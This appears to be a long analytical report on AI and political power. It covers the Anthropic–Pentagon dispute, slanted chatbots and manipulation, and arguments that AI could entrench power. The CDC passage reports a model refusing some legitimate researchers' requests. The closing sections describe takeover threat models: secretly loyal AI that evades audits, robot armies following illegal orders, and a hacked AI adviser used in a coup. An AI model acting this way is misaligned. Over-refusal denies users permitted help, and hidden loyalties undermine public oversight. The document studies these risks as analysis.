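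The threat to auditing is most direct for automated decisions. A model that refuses someone a benefit can produce an explanation, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite evidence that a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its answer. A court can question a human caseworker under oath, and the caseworker has a reputation to protect. Appeals are also too slow to examine more than a few of the millions of decisions one system can make, and trade secrets may keep investigators from examining the model. Private companies could benefit from the same obstacles, because to prove misconduct, a regulator has to reconstruct how the company made its decisions.

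The working draft argues that all seven threats are already visible to some degree, but its evidence is uneven. It cites experiments on the effects on belief, including the one on writing assistants by Jakesch and colleagues. Its claim that governments take on their suppliers' values rests mostly on comparisons with payment networks and social media, and it gives no example of a model's built-in values changing a public decision.

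### Dependence on a supplier

When AI does officials' work, its developer influences which requests the system refuses. Developers write documents, often called constitutions or model specs, that set out how a model should treat sensitive subjects, and a government that buys the model also gets the developer's choices. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare this to a country's dependence on foreign chips or cloud computing. The influence of a model can be harder to notice than the loss of a chip supply, because a state may not realize that the model describes a policy question in its developer's terms. Buyers can change much of a model's behavior through their own system prompts or further training, so the developer's defaults matter most to governments that lack the staff or authority to make those changes.

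A government can also download an open-weight model, adapt it and run it on its own machines, where no supplier can switch it off. It still needs chips, however, and the leading suppliers offer more support and firmer contracts. Buying from several suppliers also reduces the risk.

AI suppliers might not sell their best systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that a company could use its most advanced models internally to build up power without outsiders noticing (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025).

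### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Their contracts allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two prohibitions, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts.

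Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law predated what AI makes possible. So a promise to obey the law would not have met his concern. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the military had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. On 24 February 2026, he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The judge later observed that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it.

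Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that day, and the Treasury did so within about a week. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days from 5 March, until the start of September, to do the same. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that some classified work had still not moved by 11 September. Some civilian agencies could drop Anthropic in days while the military needed more than six months, which gives a rough measure of how much each depended on it.

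#### What Anthropic could still control

In a memo justifying the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence for this. It found that control of the classified and other military systems is divided as follows.

| | Anthropic | Department of Defense |
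|---|---|---|
| Training | Decides how to train the model | Tests each new model before approving it |
| Usage limits | Can put them in a contract, but cannot enforce them technically | Can reject the contract and choose another supplier |
| Prompts | Cannot see them | Writes them |
| Model in use | Cannot access, alter or shut it down | Decides when to use or remove it |

Anthropic also can't update a delivered model like ordinary software. It has to train a new one, which the Pentagon then tests before accepting. The operator of a public chatbot, by contrast, can rewrite its system prompt in minutes. A supplier's safeguards did interfere with public work in 2025, when Claude's ordinary commercial version refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the judge saw no sign of malice.

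#### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and permanently blocked the designation, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports. The law Hegseth had used covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no reason to think Anthropic would do that.

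Hegseth had also designated the company under a second law. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear it would add more. The judges accepted that the company's intentions might be noble, but said the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought that this law, like the first, required malicious intent.

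The rulings differ partly because the courts focused on different stages of the model's use. Lin rejected the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. The appeals court was concerned about what the company might build into the model before then, when a developer does have control. Testing reduces that risk, and Lin noted that the government had not explained why its own tests would miss hidden biases. But testers can only try the situations they think of. At the appeal hearing, one of the majority judges called the model a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

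The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own work but does not bar other agencies from using it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed similar rulings before.

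The Pentagon could not make Anthropic remove its two restrictions, but it could buy from other developers, and Anthropic lost the customer to whom the restrictions mattered most. Other developers have now seen what may happen to a company that refuses. If they drop their own restrictions as a result, the government will have changed how AI systems behave without passing a law. Hegseth's supporters would answer that elected leaders, not a company, should decide what the military does. But both Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's demand came out of private negotiation, and Congress had not voted on either.

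### A strike the developer could not see

On 28 February 2026, the first day of American operations against Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. In June, journalists asked Amodei whether Claude had played a role in the strike. He said he did not know, because Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its models (Manson and Chang, in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*).

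The question arose because US Central Command uses the Maven Smart System, which draws on Claude and other AI tools to suggest "points of interest" and speed up decisions. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Sparks Outrage After Smiling Through Question on Schoolgirls Killed* notes that there is no public evidence that Claude selected the school. When Manson and Chang reported Amodei's remarks, the Pentagon was still investigating the strike and had not publicly claimed responsibility.

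Amodei said he thought the military had followed the principle that a human makes the final decision. But he had no way to check, and the principle may mean little when people must decide very quickly. Manson and Chang report that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once, so each person may have had far longer than that to decide. But Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, fears that human approval could become a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the project that produced Maven, worries that officers will use the time AI saves to make more decisions instead of better ones.

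The developer's lack of access protects the military from a supplier that might spy on its operations or interfere with them. But it also means that Anthropic can't tell whether a customer respects the limits in its contract, and that the public depends on the military to investigate itself.

### The case for AI in government

AI could also make officials' decisions more consistent and easier to inspect. Two caseworkers may decide the same claim differently, and as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge, a caseworker may act on intuition and never record a reason. An agency can give a model thousands of test claims that differ only in the applicant's district or party, which it could hardly do with its staff. A minister who wants something improper can hint at it to an official in conversation but would have to give a model an instruction, and a court might later obtain the text. Despite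 their warnings, Schneier and Sanders want governments to use AI for translation and for faster administrative decisions.

Governments already place some constraints on AI suppliers through procurement. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top secret clearance, and federal agencies must now write the Trump administration's neutrality principles into their AI contracts. These measures mainly protect the government from its suppliers, and do much less to protect citizens from a government that gives a well-tested model improper instructions.

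Inspection also works only if someone independent can see the instructions, the records of decisions and the model itself. Secrecy can prevent this access, and in the Minab case even Claude's developer did not know whether the model had played a role. A consistent system also repeats its mistakes, so one bad instruction affects everyone it covers.

There is little evidence yet that anyone has secretly used AI to slant an agency's decisions. Schneier and Sanders describe what a leader could do, and the Pentagon's complaint concerned open contract terms, refusals such as those at the CDC, and what Anthropic might do later. Researchers could look for such a slant the way DellaVigna and Kaplan studied Fox News, which reached neighbouring towns in different years. If an agency changed a model's instructions in some offices before others, they could compare each office's decisions before and after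 the change. They would need dated copies of the instructions, which a list of the government's AI uses does not include.

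## How does influence through AI differ from ordinary influence?

Owners and governments that shape an AI system to serve their own purposes are doing what others did with newspapers and broadcasting. In *Information Access of the Oppressed*, Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja (2026) place the Grok episodes, China's rules for chatbots and the US order on "woke AI" in this tradition. They consider the danger greater today, partly because a few companies hold so much economic and political power and partly because generative AI may be able to persuade people.

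Seven features could make influence through AI different from older forms of influence. The table compares each with its closest older case. A difference counts as one of degree if the older controller had a smaller version of the same advantage, so familiar safeguards still work, but less well. It counts as one of kind if an important safeguard stops working.

| Difference | Closest older case | Verdict |
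|---|---|---|
| No payment for exposure | Press baron | Degree, and small |
| Far fewer people needed | State broadcaster | Degree, but large |
| Private answers that no one sees as a whole | Search engine | Degree; kind if compared with print or broadcasting |
| One change reaches all users at once | State broadcaster | Degree |
| Help the user asked for and trusts | Search engine | Degree |
| Constant measurement of what works | Search engine | Degree |
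| Deniability | Censor | Degree, but large |

### Exposure and staff

A political campaign has to pay to reach people, while the owner of a popular chatbot already has an audience. About a quarter of American adults used chatbots daily by June 2026, according to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). No campaign could buy that many conversations. Chen and colleagues estimate that if a campaign showed 130 million American adults an advert offering them $1 to talk to its chatbot, about 1.1 million would have a real conversation and 57,000 would change their minds.

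A chatbot's owner has a large advantage over a political campaign, which has to pay for exposure, but hardly any over a newspaper owner. Press barons did not pay for exposure either. Readers bought the paper for the sport or the crossword and got the owner's politics with it, just as Mediaset's viewers came for soap operas. Newspaper owners and chatbot companies both spend their money earlier, on building something people want, and both can lose their audience if they abuse its trust.

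Influence through AI can depend on the cooperation of fewer people than ordinary influence does. The head of a state broadcaster needs editors, reporters and presenters to carry out a slant, and any of them can refuse. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the leaders of technology companies can alter a system used by billions of people without anyone else's willing cooperation. His example is Mark Zuckerberg's decision to have Facebook's feed spread less politically polarising material.

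For now, influencing people through an AI system still takes some cooperation from others, but less than doing it through a social media platform. Zuckerberg needed engineers to make changes at Facebook, and about 80 people reportedly worked on the boost for Elon Musk's posts, which became public because insiders talked. Editing a system prompt takes fewer people, and by xAI's account, single employees twice did it without approval. The model also writes the slanted text, so the controller doesn't need writers, who might refuse. But someone still has to give the instruction, and a few colleagues can usually see it and could object or make it public.

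### Private answers from a shared setting

People outside the company cannot examine a chatbot's output as they can a newspaper's. A newspaper prints much the same pages for all its readers. Rivals can quote them, critics can count the stories, and historians can look them up decades later. Each chatbot answer goes to one person, and Lazar notes that a chatbot can fit its reply to what the user seems to want and never give the same answer twice. The company may store the conversations, but it has far too many for its staff to read.

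People can only answer a message they know about. A candidate can reply to a hostile editorial the next morning, but not to a million private conversations with an AI system. Auditors can sample the system's answers, as the Princeton researchers did through volunteers' accounts, but they find a slant only on the subjects they think to ask about. This lack of visibility makes AI different in kind from print and broadcasting, though search engines had already introduced much of it, since their results can vary between users and disappear when the page closes. A list of links at least shows the user that other sources exist.

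A state broadcaster with a monopoly could already put one message before a whole country in an evening, so the speed of influence through AI is only partly new. Lazar contrasts algorithms with laws and languages, which also affect everyone but which nobody can change quickly or alone. Governments have to publicise a new law and rely on most people to comply. A chatbot's operator can give it a new instruction without doing either, and that instruction also covers questions that no one has asked yet, in every country where the product is available.

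Such reach has drawbacks for the controller. A broadcaster's editor hears a bulletin before the public does, but xAI could not read Grok's answers in advance and discovered what its instructions had done when Grok praised Hitler. An abrupt change also reaches every journalist and auditor who uses the product, so a controller who wanted to stay unnoticed would have to move slowly and accept a smaller effect.

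### Trust, measurement and denial

People go to chatbots for help. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes voters who treat them as nonpartisan researchers and as a substitute for news coverage and voter guides. Some people also use chatbots for emotional support, which few sought from a newspaper. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2026), one in ten American adults had used them this way.

Search engine users also ask questions and tend to trust the first result, but a chatbot writes the finished answer, so its user may never look at a source. Doctors and lawyers have given trusted advice for centuries, but each serves relatively few people and has professional duties to them. Trust in chatbots has limits. In April 2026, 63% of adults surveyed by Verasight were uncomfortable using one to choose a candidate, and 38% were completely uncomfortable. The same people might still accept a chatbot's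 summary of a tax proposal, because they would not suspect that anyone was trying to influence their vote.

Press barons knew how many copies they sold, but not whether an article had changed anyone's mind. A controller of an AI system who can run experiments on millions of users can measure this. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that how persuasive a message seems is rarely related to how much it changes opinions, so guessing is a poor substitute for measurement. They criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on how persuasive messages seemed when it assessed the political risks of its model o1.

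Search engines and social networks have run experiments of this kind for years, mostly to find out what people click on. A chatbot's operator can learn more, because users write down their opinions and objections. To train a reward model like the one in the British experiments, the operator would need users to rate their own opinions, or would have to infer those ratings. It would therefore know more than a search engine's operator about what changes opinions, but it could not check how anyone voted, so it would still be uncertain about the effect on elections.

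Censors have long been able to avoid leaving evidence. If editors censor themselves out of fear, an official may never have to issue an order and can deny having issued one. The controller of an AI system has an additional excuse because models often acquire a slant by accident, whereas an editor who drops every story about one candidate can hardly claim it was a mistake. Lazar points out that developers train models on broad and sometimes conflicting principles, and that much of how those principles apply is determined by the models' own processing. Developers therefore can't foresee every result. An accidental slant and a deliberate one may look identical in an audit, although internal records could still show the difference.

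### What is new about the combination

Most of these advantages existed before, but rarely together. Lazar uses the term "algorithmic intermediaries" for systems, such as social networks, search engines and chatbots, that carry communication between people and also shape it. Brokers, matchmakers and media companies have always had this kind of power, as does Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who destroys a marriage by controlling what Othello believes about his wife. Such go-betweens can adapt to each person but have limited reach. Laws, social norms and languages reach nearly everyone, but no individual can redesign them at will.

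An algorithmic intermediary can reach nearly everyone and adapt to each person while remaining under one company's control. Lazar asks what would happen if Shakespeare's Iago could stand between people in billions of relationships. A state broadcaster has the reach and the central control, but every listener hears the same programme. A party with thousands of canvassers can adapt its message to each household, but it depends on their cooperation. The combination of reach, adaptation and central control is the best reason for calling AI influence a new kind of power. This power still falls well short of total control because, as Lazar also stresses, users resist and the results are often unintended.

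### An illustration with 40 million voters

The following example shows how much such power might be worth in an election. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that 40 million American voters use one assistant for political information, and that a slant in its answers changes the choice of 0.5% of them:

votes changed = 40,000,000 × 0.005 = 200,000

At $100 per persuaded voter, a campaign would have to spend $20 million on adverts to persuade the same 200,000 people. If they all switch from one candidate to the other, the gap changes by 400,000 votes, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

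Both starting numbers are uncertain. Forty million is about a quarter of the people who voted in the 2024 presidential election, but only 15% of registered voters told Caucus AI in May 2026 that they planned to get political information from a chatbot. AI summaries in search results reach many more people, though. Nobody has measured how a slanted assistant affects votes. The 0.5% figure is an eighth of the share of Americans who changed their stated choice after a chatbot openly argued for a candidate.

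The price is no more certain. At the $7 per voter implied by the experts' median guess, the same votes would cost about $1.4 million. The number of votes won is a better measure of the owner's advantage than their price. Chen and colleagues estimate that a month of YouTube adverts reaching 42 million people would win about 21,000 votes, roughly a tenth of the number in this example. That estimate depends on the same low guess about how well adverts work as the $100 figure.

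The result changes a great deal with the circumstances:

| Change to the example | Calculation | Votes gained | Same result through adverts, at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 million × 0.5% | 200,000 | $20 million |
| Half the market share | 20 million × 0.5% | 100,000 | $10 million |
| A rival with 30 million users and the opposite slant | (40 million − 30 million) × 0.5% | 50,000 | $5 million |
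| Effect fades before election day | 200,000 × 5/13 | 77,000 | $7.7 million |
| Discovery: a fifth of users leave, and the slant works 28% less well on the rest | 32 million × 0.36% | 115,000 | $11.5 million |

The effect of a slanted assistant grows in proportion to its market share, but it also depends on where its users live. If a quarter of the 4.8 million people who voted in Michigan in 2016 had used the assistant, 6,000 of them would have switched. That would have changed the margin by 12,000 votes, more than the 10,704 by which Donald Trump won the state. In a safe state, the same number of switches would not change the result. Caucus AI also found that young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to plan on using chatbots, so a slant would not reach all groups equally.

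A rival with the opposite slant cancels most of the gain in the national total, but together the two slants still change the choices of 350,000 people. They may also fail to cancel in a particular state, or if each party's supporters choose the assistant slanted toward their party.

The **fading** assumption is based on the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which the effect of a single conversation shrank from 13 percentage points to 5 in about five weeks. An assistant that people consult every week could renew the effect until election day, an advantage a canvasser lacks. If the effect did fade and the rival also existed, the gain would be about 19,000 votes, slightly less than the YouTube campaign's.

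Discovery is the largest risk. The 28% comes from the experiment in which a strong warning of partisan bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. The table leaves out users who would switch their vote in protest. If three in every 1,000 of the original users abandoned the favoured candidate for this reason, that would be 120,000 votes, and the slant would have hurt the candidate more than it helped. The company would also lose $160 million a year if each of the 8 million people who left had been worth $20 a year, and it could have bought the votes it gained for $20 million.

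An owner who wanted only cheap votes would therefore be foolish to take the risk, but one who expected a friendly government to be worth billions, or thought discovery very unlikely, might still take it.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Influence can be large and still legitimate, as when a chatbot company corrects a false polling date. Philosophers usually contrast rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, with coercion, which typically uses threats. Manipulation is neither, and *Manipulation in politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes it as an important form of power that is difficult to distinguish from the others.

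The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses several accounts of what makes influence manipulative. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Others describe it as trickery that leads someone into a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or a bad reason for acting. Still others include pressure, such as nagging or making someone feel guilty. No account fits every case. For example, nagging is not hidden, and peer pressure need not involve a trick.

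For a slanted chatbot, secrecy and trickery matter most. In Robert Noggle's version of the trickery account, people can go wrong in what they pay attention to as well as in what they believe, so the account covers a case that fact-checking would miss. If every sentence about a candidate is true but most of the answer concerns a trivial mistake from 20 years ago, the user ends up giving that mistake too much weight. Whoever arranged this on purpose has manipulated the user without lying.

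The same words can be persuasion in one setting and manipulation in another. In the experiments before the American, Canadian and Polish elections, participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. If an assistant claimed to be neutral, it could use the same arguments and leave out the same facts, and its users would take its answers for impartial advice. A controller who conceals the assistant's slant exploits that belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that exaggerating one option's advantages probably works best when the target believes the other person is trying to be objective.

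A chatbot has to put one candidate first, but that doesn't entitle its owner to choose the order that helps a friend. Philosophers have debated whether a deliberate choice is any worse than an accidental one when some choice is unavoidable, as when a doctor must describe an operation as having either a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate. The encyclopedia gives the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a crowded subway car. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but he still isn't entitled to bump a rival for the job out of the door on purpose.

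Most accounts of manipulation require intent, so an accidental slant would not be manipulation even if it changed as many votes as a deliberate one. An owner who discovers the slant and keeps it because it is useful is harder to excuse.

Such influence can be wrong even when it does not involve manipulation. A social network that reminded only one party's supporters to vote would deceive nobody, but it would be unfair because of the company's power to decide who receives the reminder.

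### Domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers an account of what is wrong with such power even when nobody uses it. He belongs to the republican tradition in political thought, which is unrelated to the American party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates his idea with a slave whose master happens to be kind. If freedom only means that nobody interferes, this slave is fairly free, and he becomes freer as he learns to keep his master in a good mood. Pettit holds that the slave is unfree throughout because his master could interfere whenever he liked, a condition Pettit calls domination.

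In republican theory, power dominates people only when it is unchecked. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only if she asks 24 hours ahead. Bob can then refuse her a drink, but he doesn't dominate her, because she set the terms. Republican theorists disagree about what counts as a check in politics. Some require reliable rules that everyone knows, and others require that the people affected share control.

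Hamilton (2025) applies this idea to ranking algorithms in *Digital Domination*. He accepts that recent research has eased some fears about their effects, but argues that the algorithms still dominate users because executives can change them without answering to the people affected. On this view, ByteDance's control of TikTok was a problem even without evidence of manipulation. He sees the forced sale as a gain because it lets American lawmakers regulate the algorithm. But users have no more say under the new owners than they had before.

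Hamilton also gives the example of Victor Miller, who used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor until OpenAI cut off his access. Many people would agree with that decision, but a private company made it without any input from voters.

Hamilton responds to the objection that users can leave by arguing that avoiding these companies altogether would mean giving up much of the internet, including tools that people need for work. This is more convincing for Google than for a chatbot with several competitors. His other argument, that people who never use a product still have to live under the government its users help to elect, applies to both.

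Some philosophers deny that unused power makes anyone unfree and think only the likelihood of interference matters. Pettit replies that two people may be equally safe from interference even though only one of them has a master. Republicans want to reduce the master's power, since making him kinder would leave the relationship in place. Lazar is closer to the critics. He thinks removing every possibility of interference is neither possible nor desirable, and he measures freedom by the risk of wrongful interference. On his view, a company with careful leaders and strict internal rules makes its users freer, whereas Pettit thinks it does so only if someone outside the company can enforce the rules.

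### What, how and by whom

Lazar holds those who run algorithmic intermediaries to a high standard because he values equality between people and a community's ability to govern itself. He judges power by what it is for, how its holder uses it, and whether that holder has a right to it. Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel that reviews the company's decisions about posts, does well on the first two counts, since its decisions often seem reasonable and its procedures careful. But Facebook created it unilaterally, so in Lazar's view it lacks the right to govern. He similarly objects that AI companies train models to follow good values but decide in private which values those are.

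A thought experiment about an imaginary city, Pre-Emptopolis, is meant to show why threats are not the only form of power that needs justifying. Software there makes forbidden acts impossible, so nobody can steal, and a message that breaks the rules never arrives. The city needs no police and no duty to obey the law, but its inhabitants could still ask who gave the designers the right to choose the rules. A chatbot that leaves a candidate out of an answer has a little of this power, because the user never learns of the option and so has no argument to resist.

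In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City* (2023), a comment on Lazar's lectures, Jørgensen agrees that design choices are a form of government and must meet the standards of government. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power* quotes Lazar as saying that "never before have so many people been subject to so much private authority."

Lazar would keep this power because people gain too much from these systems to give them up, and because someone has to stop users from harassing and deceiving each other. He argues that the right to do so must come from the people affected, through democratic procedures.

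### The reply that editors have always had this power

Newspaper editors and broadcasters, who are usually unelected, also decide what the public sees. Most democracies protect a newspaper's right to take sides. It may therefore seem unfair to demand more of a chatbot company than of *The New York Times* or Fox News.

Hamilton accepts the premise of this objection. He writes that republicans could criticise the mass media for the same reason, and that AI may pose a greater threat only because it is more sophisticated. The existence of older forms of unchecked power does not excuse a new one. But if Fox News also dominates its viewers, domination alone can't explain why AI companies need special treatment. The case for that has to rest on practical differences, mainly that AI's answers are private, that fewer people could refuse, and that one owner can reach an enormous audience with a different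 message for each user.

Those differences weaken the conditions that make a partisan newspaper tolerable. Its readers generally know which side it is on, its critics can quote it, and its journalists can object. A company that announced its chatbot's political leanings, published its instructions and let outsiders study its answers would be in a similar position and have a good claim to the same freedom. A company whose assistant is presented as neutral but secretly favours a candidate has a much weaker claim, because the assistant's influence depends on users not knowing which side it is on.

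The reply is stronger as a warning about remedies. Someone has to decide what counts as neutral, and a government with that power could use it against its critics. The American order on "woke AI" names only one side's ideas as a danger. Even Lazar's democratic procedures could give the party in office influence over chatbots' answers to voters' questions about its opponents. A republican would object to that too, since it would replace one unchecked controller with another.

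## Could this influence lead to a lasting concentration of power?

Some researchers fear that control of AI could lead to a concentration of power in which a few people make the important decisions and nobody else can check them, possibly for generations. A party that loses an election because of a slanted chatbot can expose the slant and try to win the next one, but in that situation it could lose that chance. Most of these researchers have in mind AI that can do far more than influence voters, so slanted feeds and chatbots are only a small part of their argument.

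### Five premises

Most versions of the argument rely on five premises:

1. AI comes to do most of the work that people now do, including the work of officials and soldiers.
2. A few people control the best systems.
3. Rulers then need fewer people's consent, because they depend less on citizens' labour, taxes and military service.
4. Control of information makes it harder for everyone else to notice what is happening and resist it.
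5. The resulting position is hard to reverse.

Premises 1 to 3 are not enough for the conclusion. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, concentrated power does not by itself lead to permanent disempowerment, and anyone who predicts that outcome has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Premises 4 and 5 are meant to explain why they would fail.

The experiments on feeds and chatbots, which are evidence about premise 4, suggest that a controller can change some people's opinions without most of them noticing, but that the changes are usually modest and often fade. The cases of Grok and X slightly support premise 2, since one owner could change a widely used system almost at will. None of this research tests whether AI will replace workers and soldiers, whether rulers would then ignore the public, or whether anyone could undo the result. Even the evidence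 on premise 4 is indirect, because researchers measured opinions about policies and candidates, not whether people would overlook a seizure of power.

Someone can find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. These numbers are invented, and the premises are not equally necessary. For example, a leader with an army of robots might not need to hide anything, so the argument could still work if premise 4 were false.

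### Work, access and consent

Forecasts about premise 1 vary widely. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. But they put the 50% point for automating all human occupations at 2116, although the two questions sound similar. The survey also predates the advances of 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Proving a theorem is very different from running a tax office or an army, but it is now harder to name a kind of desk work that AI will never do.

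People usually found new jobs after earlier waves of automation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this happened because machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but a person still has to know which sum to do. If AI can do the complex tasks too, people may have no other work to move into.

On premise 2, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Market share is only a rough measure of control, because businesses can switch suppliers. The gap between the models companies have and the models they sell may matter more. More than two dozen people told Mills in interviews that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public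 ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

Smaller examples of such a gap had appeared in the preceding months. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic used heavily for its own coding and did not plan to release. The company called it one of many exploratory versions, and its improvement over the previous model was fairly small. OpenAI decided to limit the strongest hacking abilities of its model Astra to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Limits like these can protect the public from hackers, but they can also widen the gap because they leave the developer with abilities that nobody outside can match.

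#### How a small lead could grow

A small lead would not matter much if rivals could always catch up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why they might not. If two countries both grow by 10% a year and one is a year behind the other, the leader is always 10% larger. But if growth itself speeds up, because AI helps to build better AI, the same one-year lead becomes a larger and larger multiple. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a country's output follows this formula:

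output = 100 ÷ years left until growth would become infinite

| Years left for the leader | Leader's output | Output of a follower one year behind | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 91 | 11 |

In the table, both countries follow the same path, and the follower never slows down. A real economy would run short of energy, chips or factories long before reaching the last row, and the follower might copy the leader's discoveries. The leader therefore has to make its advantage permanent while it still has one, for example by buying up chips or lobbying for restrictions on rivals.

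#### Why rulers need people

Large projects need many people, and each of them can refuse. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Governments also need taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive. A state that wanted educated workers and a motivated army had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

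The closest existing comparison is the "rentier state", which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. Because its rulers have little need for taxes, they can ignore most citizens and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies might do the same. Oil does not have this effect everywhere; Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway is not a test of what happens when a state no longer needs its people's work or taxes.

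### AI-enabled coups

Someone might use these conditions to seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI company could do so. It focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, which the researchers thought could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

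Such AI could give a leader a workforce that obeys nobody else. Suppose an army buys robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first. If the head of state later gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and strongly opposed to breaking the law. But the Constitution was not written with robots in mind, and he is not confident that it would forbid a robot army that simply obeyed the president.

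The workforce could also be enormous. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company might be able to run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a system as capable as a person. Each could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. This estimate assumes that AI will use computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. If it does not, the workforce would be far smaller.

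A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group while appearing to work for someone else. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company best placed to create one. In 2025, it would have been very hard to do this to a prominent model unnoticed, because many employees worked on each one. But if AI systems did the development, an executive could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached models used by governments and armies. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that outside tests can miss such loyalties.

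A few people could also have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. A chief executive might demand unrestricted use of them to be more productive, or a president might do so for national security. Either could then ask for advice that no opponent could get, such as how to persuade a legislature to put loyal systems in the army. Exclusive access would therefore make the other two methods easier. Davidson doubts that it would be enough by itself, unless AI became capable enough to quickly design and build a new army.

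#### What the officers believe

In a coup, unlike in an election, control of information matters because it can change which side soldiers expect to win. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that the army already supports them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, soldiers start to act as if it were true. Even a minority can succeed this way, because the other soldiers don't know that they are the majority. Davidson thinks that 10% of an automated army would be enough for a coup if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

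Coup plotters could declare victory through an AI adviser instead of a seized radio station. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, most officers get strategic advice from the same AI system. The plotters hack it so that it tells them all at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

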